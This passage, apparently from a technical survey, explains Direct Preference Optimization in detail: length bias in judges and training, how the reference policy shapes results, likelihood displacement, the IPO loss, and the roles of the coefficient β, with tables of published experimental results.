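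Lu and colleagues' results show how length bias can go unnoticed when the judge's win rates aren't corrected for length. When they updated the reference policy during DPO training of Tulu 2 13B, the raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.2%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 15.0% to 14.2%. The average answer grew from 372 to 400 tokens.

A biased judge can also mislead developers about when to stop training. In one of Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, ordinary DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. With R-DPO, the win rate kept rising for two epochs and ended higher, with answers little more than half as long as ordinary DPO's. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns the length the judge favors and then fails to learn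 subtler signs of quality.

Length control can undervalue longer answers that are better, because the regression can't distinguish useful information from padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes work that found long responses win mainly because they contain more information. That work proposes AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length instead of adjusting the score afterwards. With either method, a good length-controlled score doesn't show that a model's answers have stayed short, so evaluations should also report average length.

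### How much each cause contributes

R-DPO's success is little evidence of what caused the extra length, because a length penalty shortens answers whatever made them long. SamPO is more informative because it changes only how the loss counts tokens and leaves the labels alone. On UltraFeedback, it removed 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added to Tulu 2 13B's answers, so the sum over tokens may account for up to about 30% of the increase there. On MultiPref, it removed none of the tokens that DPO had added.

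Ferrara and colleagues' own method instead keeps the sum over tokens and adds a fitted term for the annotators' preference for markedly longer responses. On MultiPref, this removed 45% to 51% of the added length at the two model sizes and reduced the held-out gap to between 0.00 and 0.05. About half of the increase on that dataset therefore seems to come from a preference in the labels that this term can capture. The rest has no established cause, but some of it may reflect longer answers that really were better, or pairs whose lengths differed by less than a factor of 1.5, which the fitted term ignores.

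Evidence from the data also suggests that the preference pairs cause more of the length bias than the loss does. In at least a fifth of the judged pairs in *Olmo 3*, the two responses differed in length by more than 538 tokens before filtering. When the developers limited this difference, the model's answers became substantially shorter, though its benchmark performance fell somewhat. The small length gap in Park and colleagues' datasets is consistent with this, because dividing by β turns even a weak preference in the labels into a large shift in the policy. The form of the loss seems to matter most when length predicts the label almost perfectly, as in the subset that made Tulu 2 13B collapse.

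## What the reference policy contributes

The reference policy affects the result of DPO in three ways. First, the trained policy usually starts as an exact copy of the reference, so it begins with all of the reference's tendencies. Second, the implicit reward is measured relative to the reference, so a response has an implicit reward of zero when both policies give it the same probability, however high or low that probability is. Third, the trained policy mostly keeps behaving like the reference where the preference pairs contain no information.

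The DPO loss does not itself keep the policy near the reference on responses missing from the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference gives probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. Annotators compare only A and B, and choose A 60% of the time. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when A is 1.5 times as probable as B. A policy with probabilities of 36%, 24% and 40% meets this condition, but so does one with 0.6%, 0.4% and 99%. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy that minimises the DPO loss can distribute probability in any way among responses that never appear in the data. In RLHF, the KL penalty covers every response the policy might write, so each reward function has a single optimal policy. In DPO, the policy stays near the reference on response C only because it started there and training on the pairs has not moved it away.

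Developers normally use one model as both the starting point and the reference, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some experiments have used a different model as the reference or left the reference out of the loss.

### Correct rewards, wrong preferences

Because the implicit reward measures a change from the reference policy, it can rank two responses correctly while the policy still gives the worse one a higher probability. This can happen with the log-ratios of +2 and −3 used earlier.

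| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, after DPO | Log-ratio | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −118 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −110 | −113 | −3 | −0.3 |

Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the chosen one. If DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by a margin of 5, the rejected response is still about 150 times as probable, although the implicit reward favours the chosen response. The policy prefers the chosen response only once the margin exceeds 10. The optimal margin is the log-odds that annotators prefer the better response, divided by β. To reverse the policy's order, annotators would therefore have to pick the better response more than 73% of the time at β = 0.1, but only more than about 52.5% of the time at β = 0.01.

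*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this reversal happens. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, two models trained with DPO, each reached only 42% on a standard validation set. According to the same formula, their accuracy at the exact optimum would have been at least 90%, and 99% at the median of the β values considered.

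The gap arises because DPO rarely reverses the reference's order. If the reference already ranks a pair correctly, a loss of 0.6 or less on that pair guarantees that the policy does too. In the example above, the loss would have to fall below 0.313 before the policy ranked the pair correctly. If the reference favoured the rejected response by 50 instead of 10, the loss would have to fall below 0.007, and the pair's gradient would have almost vanished long before then.

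In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested how the two kinds of accuracy depend on β. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from two SFT models, mistral-7b (based on Mistral 7B) and tulu-2-7b (based on Llama 2 7B). The table shows the share of validation pairs that the implicit reward and the policy each ranked correctly.

| β | mistral-7b, implicit reward | mistral-7b, policy | tulu-2-7b, implicit reward | tulu-2-7b, policy |
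|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 50.0% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The policy's ranking accuracy depends heavily on β, while the implicit reward is about equally accurate at every β. At β = 0.1, mistral-7b's implicit reward ranks 71.8% of pairs correctly, but the policy ranks them no better than chance. A smaller β lets the policy move far enough from the reference to reverse more of the reference's rankings.

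Higher ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better model. At β = 0.005, tulu-2-7b ranked 68% of pairs correctly but produced degenerate text. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the policy is close to the reference, but move in opposite directions once it is far away. Length also distorts ranking accuracy. A longer text has a lower total probability, and chosen responses are usually longer, so a model can rank the rejected response higher merely because it is shorter. When Chen and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length, Zephyr's accuracy rose from 42% to 54%.

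For an inherited bias, the total probability of all texts with the attribute matters more than the ranking of two particular texts. That probability depends on the reference policy as well as the implicit reward. If the implicit reward is neutral about headings, the policy uses them about as often as the reference did, rather than half the time.

### The condition on the reference

A recent paper argues that this dependence on the reference undermines the theory behind DPO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF only if the following holds for every pair:

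log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

The left side is the reference policy's log-probability ratio between the chosen and rejected responses, which is −10 in the example above. The right side is minus the true reward gap divided by β. If the gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the right side is −5, and the pair fails the condition. The optimal RLHF policy then gives the rejected response the higher probability, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward.

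Yang and colleagues argue that RLHF balances the reward against the reference, whereas the DPO loss on a labelled pair keeps falling however large the margin gets. They also describe a region in which a policy can get stuck. There, the policy has improved on the reference, so its loss is lower, but it still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and its gradient weakens as the margin grows.

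This argument shows less than its title suggests. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the derivation of the DPO loss from RLHF is valid whether or not the condition holds. The unlimited margin comes from treating a single label as certain. If annotators judge a pair many times and sometimes disagree, the DPO loss has its minimum at a finite margin, as in the heading example, and this is also the RLHF optimum even if the reference fails the condition. With only one label, the margin can grow without limit even for pairs that satisfy the condition, and so can the reward gap in a separate reward model trained on that label. Kim and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO share an optimal policy when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, without any condition on how the reference ranks the pairs. The inequality therefore identifies when that shared optimum still prefers the worse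 response, not when the two methods have different optima.

Understood this way, the condition fails often. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct violated it on 45.5% of preference pairs at β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference's preferences had a standard deviation of 46.69. The 0.20 average seems too low, since it implies a win rate barely above 50%, but even a 70% win rate would raise it only to 8.5, still far below the standard deviation. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in response length, which can change log-probability by hundreds.

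They also deliberately made the reference worse. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs without changing their labels. Violations rose from 52.9% to 60.0% across the three versions. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while their own method, which adds a margin to the loss, scored between 24.3% and 27.6%. A bad starting model thus still hurt DPO even when the labels were good. The test can't separate the effect of the reference in the loss from the effect of the starting point, because the same damaged model was used for both.

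### Biases already present before DPO

A bias from pretraining or SFT can survive DPO even if no annotator shares it, because the labels only multiply the reference policy's odds of using an attribute. Neutral labels leave the bias unchanged, and opposing labels may be too weak to reverse it.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic et al., 2024) studies this for harms to transgender and nonbinary people. It compares four base models with versions trained by SFT, by DPO directly from the base model, and by SFT followed by DPO. The DPO runs used β = 0.1 and three preference datasets for making models helpful and harmless, including the dataset named Helpful and Harmless. Each model continued prompts in which a person discloses a gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid", and a classifier judged whether the continuation showed negative regard for that person. The table gives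 the share of negative continuations for transgender and nonbinary identities minus the share for binary ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Base | After SFT | DPO from the base model | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

For every model, the gap was larger when DPO followed SFT than when it started from the base model. For Pythia 6.9B, it was almost twice as large. Since the preference data and β were the same, this is good evidence that the result depends on the model DPO starts from. SFT can also add more bias than DPO. Llama 13B's gap rose by over eight points during SFT and by less than one point during the subsequent DPO.

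DPO from the base model is not a reliable remedy either. Ovalle and colleagues count three models whose gap it reduced, but Llama 7B's decrease, from 7.0 to 6.8, is well within the margin of error, and Llama 13B's gap more than doubled. For Llama 13B, either the preference data introduced the bias or training strengthened a tendency that was weak in the base model. The datasets contain discussions that could have contributed, such as Reddit debates about transgender athletes. Ovalle and colleagues say that separating the effects of the data from those of existing bias was beyond their study's scope.

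They also examined the implicit reward directly, using 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences. The sentences in each pair were identical except that one was about a transgender or nonbinary group and the other about a binary one. They recorded which sentence had the higher log-ratio. For a model with no preference, this would be the sentence about the transgender or nonbinary group 50% of the time. The rates ranged from 51% for Pythia 2.8B to 92% for Llama 13B, both trained with SFT and DPO.

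The implicit reward measures how DPO changed a preference, not how strong the preference is in the finished model. For example, after SFT and DPO, Pythia 2.8B's implicit reward was almost neutral, yet its continuations had a gap of 14.7 points, the same as the base model's. The two tests use different texts, so their results needn't agree exactly, but we would expect a neutral implicit reward if DPO left an existing bias unchanged.

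Ovalle and colleagues then checked whether the implicit reward was higher for stigmatising sentences that were already more probable under the reference. The correlation was weakly positive for the Llama models (0.08 to 0.21) and negative for Pythia (−0.37 to −0.01). Llama 13B with SFT and DPO had the highest selection rate but a correlation of only 0.08, so the probabilities the reference assigns to these sentences explain little of what DPO added.

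### When both responses lose probability

During DPO, the chosen response can lose probability along with the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is harmless if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur without limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training pairs, which were the earlier explanations. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer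 "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of it moved harmlessly to other spellings of "yes".

The cause is how a model scores tokens. It represents the preceding text and each possible next token as vectors, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector and the text's. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels out.

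In a simplified example, suppose each token has one coordinate for negation and one for emphasis, with "Yes" at (−1, 0), "No" at (1, 0.5) and "Never" at (1, 1.5). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowers emphasis and leaves negation unchanged. After four units of movement in that direction, the score of "No" has fallen by 2 and that of "Never" by 6, while that of "Yes" has not changed. If "No" started at 85%, "Never" at 5% and "Yes" at 10%, "No" falls to 53% and "Yes" rises to 46%. The odds of "No" against "Never" have grown by a factor of about 55, which lowers the loss, but the model now agrees with the statement nearly half the time.

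For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the same analysis. Let H_w be the sum of the model's text vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w, and higher values should mean more displacement. They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs. Subsets with higher scores showed more displacement in every model, and the chosen responses in the lowest-scoring pairs became more probable. Earlier work had proposed using the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, but this did not predict displacement.

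In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. This may help explain why Tulu 2 13B deteriorated so badly when Lu and colleagues trained it only on pairs whose chosen response was shorter, although nobody has tested the connection.

DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often even when the only goal of the training is refusal. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. DPO reduced its refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop.

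Displacement is common in ordinary training too. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that, on test data, the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency to push both probabilities toward zero. Kim and colleagues found that a training step on a whole dataset lowered the chosen response's probability for many pairs. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses.

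Not everyone considers displacement a defect. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) suggests that broad goals like following instructions require the policy to spread its probability more evenly than the reference does. Chosen responses are often among those to which the reference assigns the most probability, so their probability falls. Razin and colleagues agree that displacement is probably often harmless, given how well DPO models do on general benchmarks. Spreading probability more evenly could explain the harmless cases, but not why probability should move from "No" to "Yes".

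### Stronger and updated references

The reference limits how far the policy moves, so a better reference might help. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the starting models the same and changing only the reference in the loss. Their new references were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.55 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best score over the β values they tried.

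| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| tulu-2-7b | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Using the newer Mistral model as a stronger reference improved mistral-7b, but the same reference left tulu-2-7b worse than before DPO. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference must be compatible with the starting model, for instance by descending from the same or a related base model. The table fits this conclusion, but it covers only four combinations, and some results look noisy. For example, with Llama 3 as the reference, mistral-7b scored 9.59 at β = 1.0, 15.37 at 0.01 and 11.70 at 0.005.

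The best β also changed, from 0.01 to 0.02 when the starting model was its own reference to 1.0 when each model had the stronger reference that suited it. A large β makes sense if the reference is better than the starting model, because staying close to the reference is then an improvement.

Training concentrates on pairs where the reference favours the chosen response more strongly than the starting model does. Suppose the starting model favours the chosen response by 2 in log-odds and the reference favours it by 8. The margin then begins at −6 instead of zero, and at β = 1 the gradient weight is almost 1. If they favour the rejected response by those same amounts, the margin begins at +6 and the weight is about 0.002. This weighting may filter out some bad labels, but it gives extra weight to any bias that the reference shares with the annotators. The policy can also pick up the reference's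 biases, and mistral-7b's score of 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, is consistent with that.

Another option is to update the reference during training. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gorbatovski and colleagues that found this improves DPO. Kim and colleagues also recommend iterative training that uses the latest policy as the reference in each round, so that the policy can reach good responses that were very unlikely at first.

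Updating the reference amplifies a bias in the labels. Each new reference resets all margins to zero, so the next round adds the same preference again. If annotators choose answers with headings 60% of the time and β is 1, a policy that starts out using headings 50% of the time reaches 60% at the optimum of the first round, 69% after the second and 77% after the third. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the β. Zhang and colleagues' iterative runs fit this pattern, though they also generated new answers each round.

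### Training without a reference

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference from the loss, so the reward of a response was β · log π_θ(y|x). This corresponds to an RLHF objective that rewards variety in the policy's output instead of penalising distance from a reference. They started from mistral-7b and report the best β for each method.

| Training | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Policy's ranking accuracy | Average length in tokens | Best β |
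|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 | 100 |

The policy trained without a reference ranked more pairs correctly but scored lower, and its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. Liu and colleagues trace this to the token that ends a response. The model without a reference gave this token more extreme probabilities, but those probabilities differed less between chosen and rejected responses.

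The formula suggests how leaving out the reference can create a length bias that the labels don't contain. If each token costs about 1 in log-probability, a 300-token response has a log-probability of −300 and a 100-token response one of −100. DPO subtracts the reference's values, so the margin starts at zero whichever response won. Without the reference, the margin starts at −200 if the long response won and at +200 if the short one did, so only the labels that favour long responses have a noticeable gradient. Even if annotators chose each response half the time, the loss would be lowest when both were equally probable, which requires raising the long response's log-probability by 200 relative to the short one's.

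Reference-free methods therefore need some other constraint. SimPO averages over tokens, which makes the two responses in this example equal at the start. ORPO adds an SFT term that keeps the chosen responses probable. Liu and colleagues point out that ORPO's reported advantage over DPO depended on which DPO model it was compared with. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the DPO model Zephyr, which scored 13.42 with β = 0.1, but lower than their own DPO model, which scored 16.25 with β = 0.01.

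In a newer comparison, Yang and colleagues started all methods from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used pairs derived from UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult questions from real users.

| Method | Reference in the loss | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| ORPO | No | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| DPO | Yes | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | No | 25.9% | 30.0% |
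| Yang and colleagues' method | Yes | 26.6% | 32.6% |

SimPO's lead over DPO is small, and their 90% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. ORPO is clearly behind both. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, but less obviously in how SimPO, DPO and ORPO ranked. SimPO did worse in the Tulu 3 developers' tests, so its advantage does not carry over to every setting.

These comparisons measured answer quality, not inherited bias. Dropping the reference from the loss removes the baseline from which DPO measures change, but the policy still starts from an SFT model and inherits its habits. If the preference pairs neither favor nor penalize a habit, a reference-free loss doesn't specifically train the policy to lose it.

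## What β controls in the formula and during training

The coefficient β comes from the RLHF objective, where it weights the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. In the DPO loss, β also determines how consistently annotators are assumed to choose the better response, and it multiplies every gradient. Because of this multiplication, a larger β can move the policy further from the reference than a smaller one would in the same number of training steps.

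### Three roles of one coefficient

The usual derivation assumes a fixed amount of noise in the labels. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes the noise explicit by dividing the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model by a noise scale s:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / s )

With a small s, annotators nearly always pick the better response, even when the gap is slight. With a large s, they choose almost at random. If λ is the price of KL divergence in the RLHF objective, the reward gap equals λ times the margin. The preference probability is then σ( (λ/s) · margin ), so the coefficient in the DPO loss is

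β = λ / s

The standard formula sets the noise scale s to 1, which makes β equal to the KL penalty weight. The labels determine only the ratio of the penalty weight to s, so a β of 0.1 can mean a penalty weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a penalty weight of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2.

For a pair with a margin of 5, DPO predicts that annotators choose the first response 62% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 1. When β is small, the policy therefore has to move much further from the reference to account for equally consistent labels.

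The third role appears in the gradient weight of a pair, β · σ(−β · margin), where β occurs twice. The β in front scales the whole gradient, while the β inside σ determines how quickly the gradient fades as the margin grows. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call these effects scale and saturation in *SP2DPO*. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same two effects for a loss that uses average log-probabilities per token and no reference policy.

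| Margin of the pair | Gradient weight at β = 0.1 | Gradient weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.0993 | 0.0062 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.0500 | 0.0050 |
| 31 | 0.0043 | 0.0042 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |

At the start of training, the larger β gives every pair ten times the weight. Beyond a margin of about 31, the smaller β gives more weight, because the gradient at β = 0.1 has almost vanished. Changing β therefore differs from changing the learning rate, which would multiply all four rows by the same number.

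### Why published descriptions contradict each other

Most descriptions say that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. He et al. write the opposite, that larger values produce stronger updates and smaller ones hold the policy closer to the reference.

The first description fits the optimum, where the margin for a 60% preference is 4.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.405 at β = 1. The second fits the first training steps, when every pair has a gradient weight of β/2. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the policy initially moves ten times as fast at β = 1 as at β = 0.1, although the optimum at β = 1 is ten times closer to the reference. A small β therefore keeps the policy near the reference only if training ends before the policy has moved far.

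Notation causes some of the confusion too. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β instead of β, so in its formulas a larger β means a weaker penalty.

### When one response always wins

Azar and colleagues argued in 2023 that β no longer constrains the policy when the labels are unanimous. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues restate the argument in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025). If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap. Dividing that gap by any β leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never produces the losing response.

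Suppose ten annotators compare two responses and β is 0.1. If nine choose the first response, the optimal margin is about 22. If all ten do, the average loss is −log σ(0.1 · margin), which keeps falling as the margin grows. It is about 0.0067 at a margin of 50 and 0.00005 at a margin of 100. With β = 10, the loss reaches the same values at margins of 0.5 and 1, but it still has no minimum.

Ten matching votes don't show that all annotators agree. If annotators prefer the first response 80% of the time, ten of them will all choose it in about 11% of cases. When a dataset has only one label per pair, every pair is unanimous by default. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the error as inferring a preference probability of 1 from a few observations, after which the policy overfits however strong the KL penalty is.

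Fisch and colleagues analyze DPO on a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, with a policy that can set the probability of each response separately. The DPO loss is lowest when all rejected responses have a probability of zero and all chosen ones have a probability above zero, however small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset. In their analysis, β affects how fast training approaches such a policy but not where it ends up.

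In theory, a separate reward model has the same problem. But *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Azar and colleagues' view that the reward model is an important source of regularisation in practice. Developers stop training it at some point, so its scores are finite and the KL penalty can counteract them.

The objection is weaker for most inherited biases than for single pairs. Suppose answers with headings win in 60% of pairs and each pair has one label. To push every margin to infinity, the policy would have to memorise which individual answers won. If it treats headings the same way in all pairs, the optimal shift toward them is 0.405/β, which is finite because headings sometimes lose. The danger is greater for an attribute that wins every time, because no β limits how strongly DPO can come to favour it. For one pair of generators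 that Curci and colleagues tested, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected maths answers.

### The IPO loss and its limits

Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Its policy maximises the probability of winning against a response from a fixed policy, minus β times the KL divergence. This probability can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous pair has a finite optimal margin. The loss for one pair is

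L_IPO = ( margin − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5, and the loss rises again above that. If a share p of the labels favor a response, the average loss is lowest at a margin of (p − 1/2)/β. The table compares the two losses at β = 0.1 for a reference policy that gives two responses equal probability. The percentages show how often the optimal policy produces the preferred response.

| Votes for the response | DPO margin | DPO policy | IPO margin | IPO policy |
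|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 4.05 | 98.3% | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.0 | over 99.9% | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| 99 of 100 | 46.0 | over 99.9% | 4.9 | 99.3% |
| All | no limit | 100% | 5.0 | 99.3% |

With IPO, β also limits the policy again on unanimous pairs. At β = 1, their target margin is 0.5, and the policy produces the winning response only 62% of the time. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. However, IPO can still amplify a biased label. A 60% preference becomes 73% in the table, and at β = 0.01 it would exceed 99.9%.

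IPO uses the same target for all pairs, whether the preferred answer won a single vote because of its layout or won because the other answer was dangerous. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the signal from pairs with a small true reward gap and weakens the signal from pairs with a large one.

The target can also be too small to correct the reference policy. Chen and colleagues show that a policy with zero IPO loss ranks a pair correctly only if the target margin exceeds the rejected response's log-odds advantage under the reference policy. If that advantage is 10, a target of 5 leaves the rejected response ahead by 5, and only a β below 0.05 would reverse the order.

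*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, so both responses can still lose probability to others that appear in no preference pair. Fisch and colleagues found that IPO did not protect against biased preference data as well as their own method, which trains the implicit reward to match the scores of an explicit reward model. On unbiased data, the methods performed about equally.

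### Between the reference and the labels

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the optimal policy approaches the reference as β grows, and approaches a policy that always gives the single most preferred response as β shrinks. When annotators disagree, lowering β therefore does not move the policy gradually from the reference to their own mix of preferences.

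If annotators' choices among three responses, A, B and C, correspond to proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%, they prefer A to B two thirds of the time (0.6/0.9) and B to C three quarters of the time (0.3/0.4). When Hu and colleagues trained a small three-response policy on such preferences with β = 0.00001, both DPO and IPO produced policies that gave A practically every time.

In DPO, the optimal probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by s^(1/β), where s is the response's share among the annotators. The table shows the results for a reference policy that favours C.

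| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' proportions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reference policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| DPO optimum, β = 10 | 11.3% | 31.8% | 56.9% |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 28.6% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.5 | 52.2% | 39.1% | 8.7% |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

No value of β reproduces the annotators' proportions of 60%, 30% and 10% here. If the reference gave the three responses equal probability, β = 1 would match those proportions exactly, and smaller values would exaggerate the differences between them.

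Hu and colleagues also show that with one β for all prompts, DPO can't improve the policy on prompts where it needs a large change without making it worse on prompts where the reference already matches the annotators. For example, if annotators choose headings 60% of the time and the reference policy already uses them at that rate, DPO at β = 1 still raises the rate to 69%.

They propose a loss that can let the policy stop at the annotators' proportions. They acknowledge that whether this is the right goal depends on the use. A policy that keeps a 60% bias at 60% is less biased than one that amplifies it to 98%, but users may prefer a policy that always gives the best answer to one that gives the worst answer 10% of the time.

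These results assume that both responses in a pair sometimes win. Hu and colleagues find that when each pair has only one label, the DPO optimum doesn't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β. They attribute the reference policy's influence in practice to early stopping and other limits on training.

Such limits also weaken the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. In a small test, Hu and colleagues added the same penalty on large probabilities to both objectives. The two optimal policies were identical without the penalty and differed more as the penalty grew stronger.

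### How far training moves the policy

Kruzhilov's August 2026 preprint analyses where training stops when the learning rate is fixed and only β changes. He assumes that a pair no longer has a noticeable effect once its gradient weight falls below a stopping tolerance τ. This single number represents the limits set by noise in the updates, a declining learning rate, and a fixed number of steps.

Setting the gradient weight β · σ(−β · margin) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

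margin reached = (1/β) · ln( β/τ − 1 ), for β above 2τ

The gradient weight starts at β/2, so if β is 2τ or less, the weight is already at or below the tolerance τ when training begins, and the policy doesn't move. Kruzhilov calls this range a dead zone. Above 2τ, the margin rises steeply, peaks at a β of about 4.6τ, and then declines. For τ = 0.0006, the formula gives a margin of 0 at β = 0.0012, about 464 at 0.0028, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1.

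Each of the contradictory descriptions of β is therefore right on one side of the peak. A larger β moves the policy further from the reference when β is below about 0.0028 and keeps it closer when β is above that value.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, with plain gradient descent, which changes each parameter by the gradient times the learning rate. In the main test, with five random seeds for each β, the KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The smallest β, 0.0005, gave the smallest divergence, 0.04.

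The table adds results from a wider range of β and compares the measured margins on validation pairs with the formula. Most of the added β values had two to five seeds, but β = 0.2 had only one.

| β | Margin from the formula (τ = 0.0006) | Average margin measured | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
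| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 105 | 29 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The measurements rise and fall as predicted, but most measured margins are only about a third of the calculated ones. Kruzhilov explains that the formula gives a ceiling for one idealised pair, whereas the measurements average over many different pairs. The policy also moved a considerable distance at β = 0.001, even though that value is in the predicted dead zone.

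Kruzhilov estimated τ from the position of the peak, so that position is not independent evidence. A second estimate, from the shape of the whole curve, gave a similar value of 0.00064, but it used the same runs. A developer cannot look up τ before training because it depends on the model, the data and the learning rate.

The measured size of the first gradients supports the basic mechanism more directly. It was proportional to β to within about 2% as β varied by a factor of 20. Most other losses in the DPO family have the same factor of β in their gradients.

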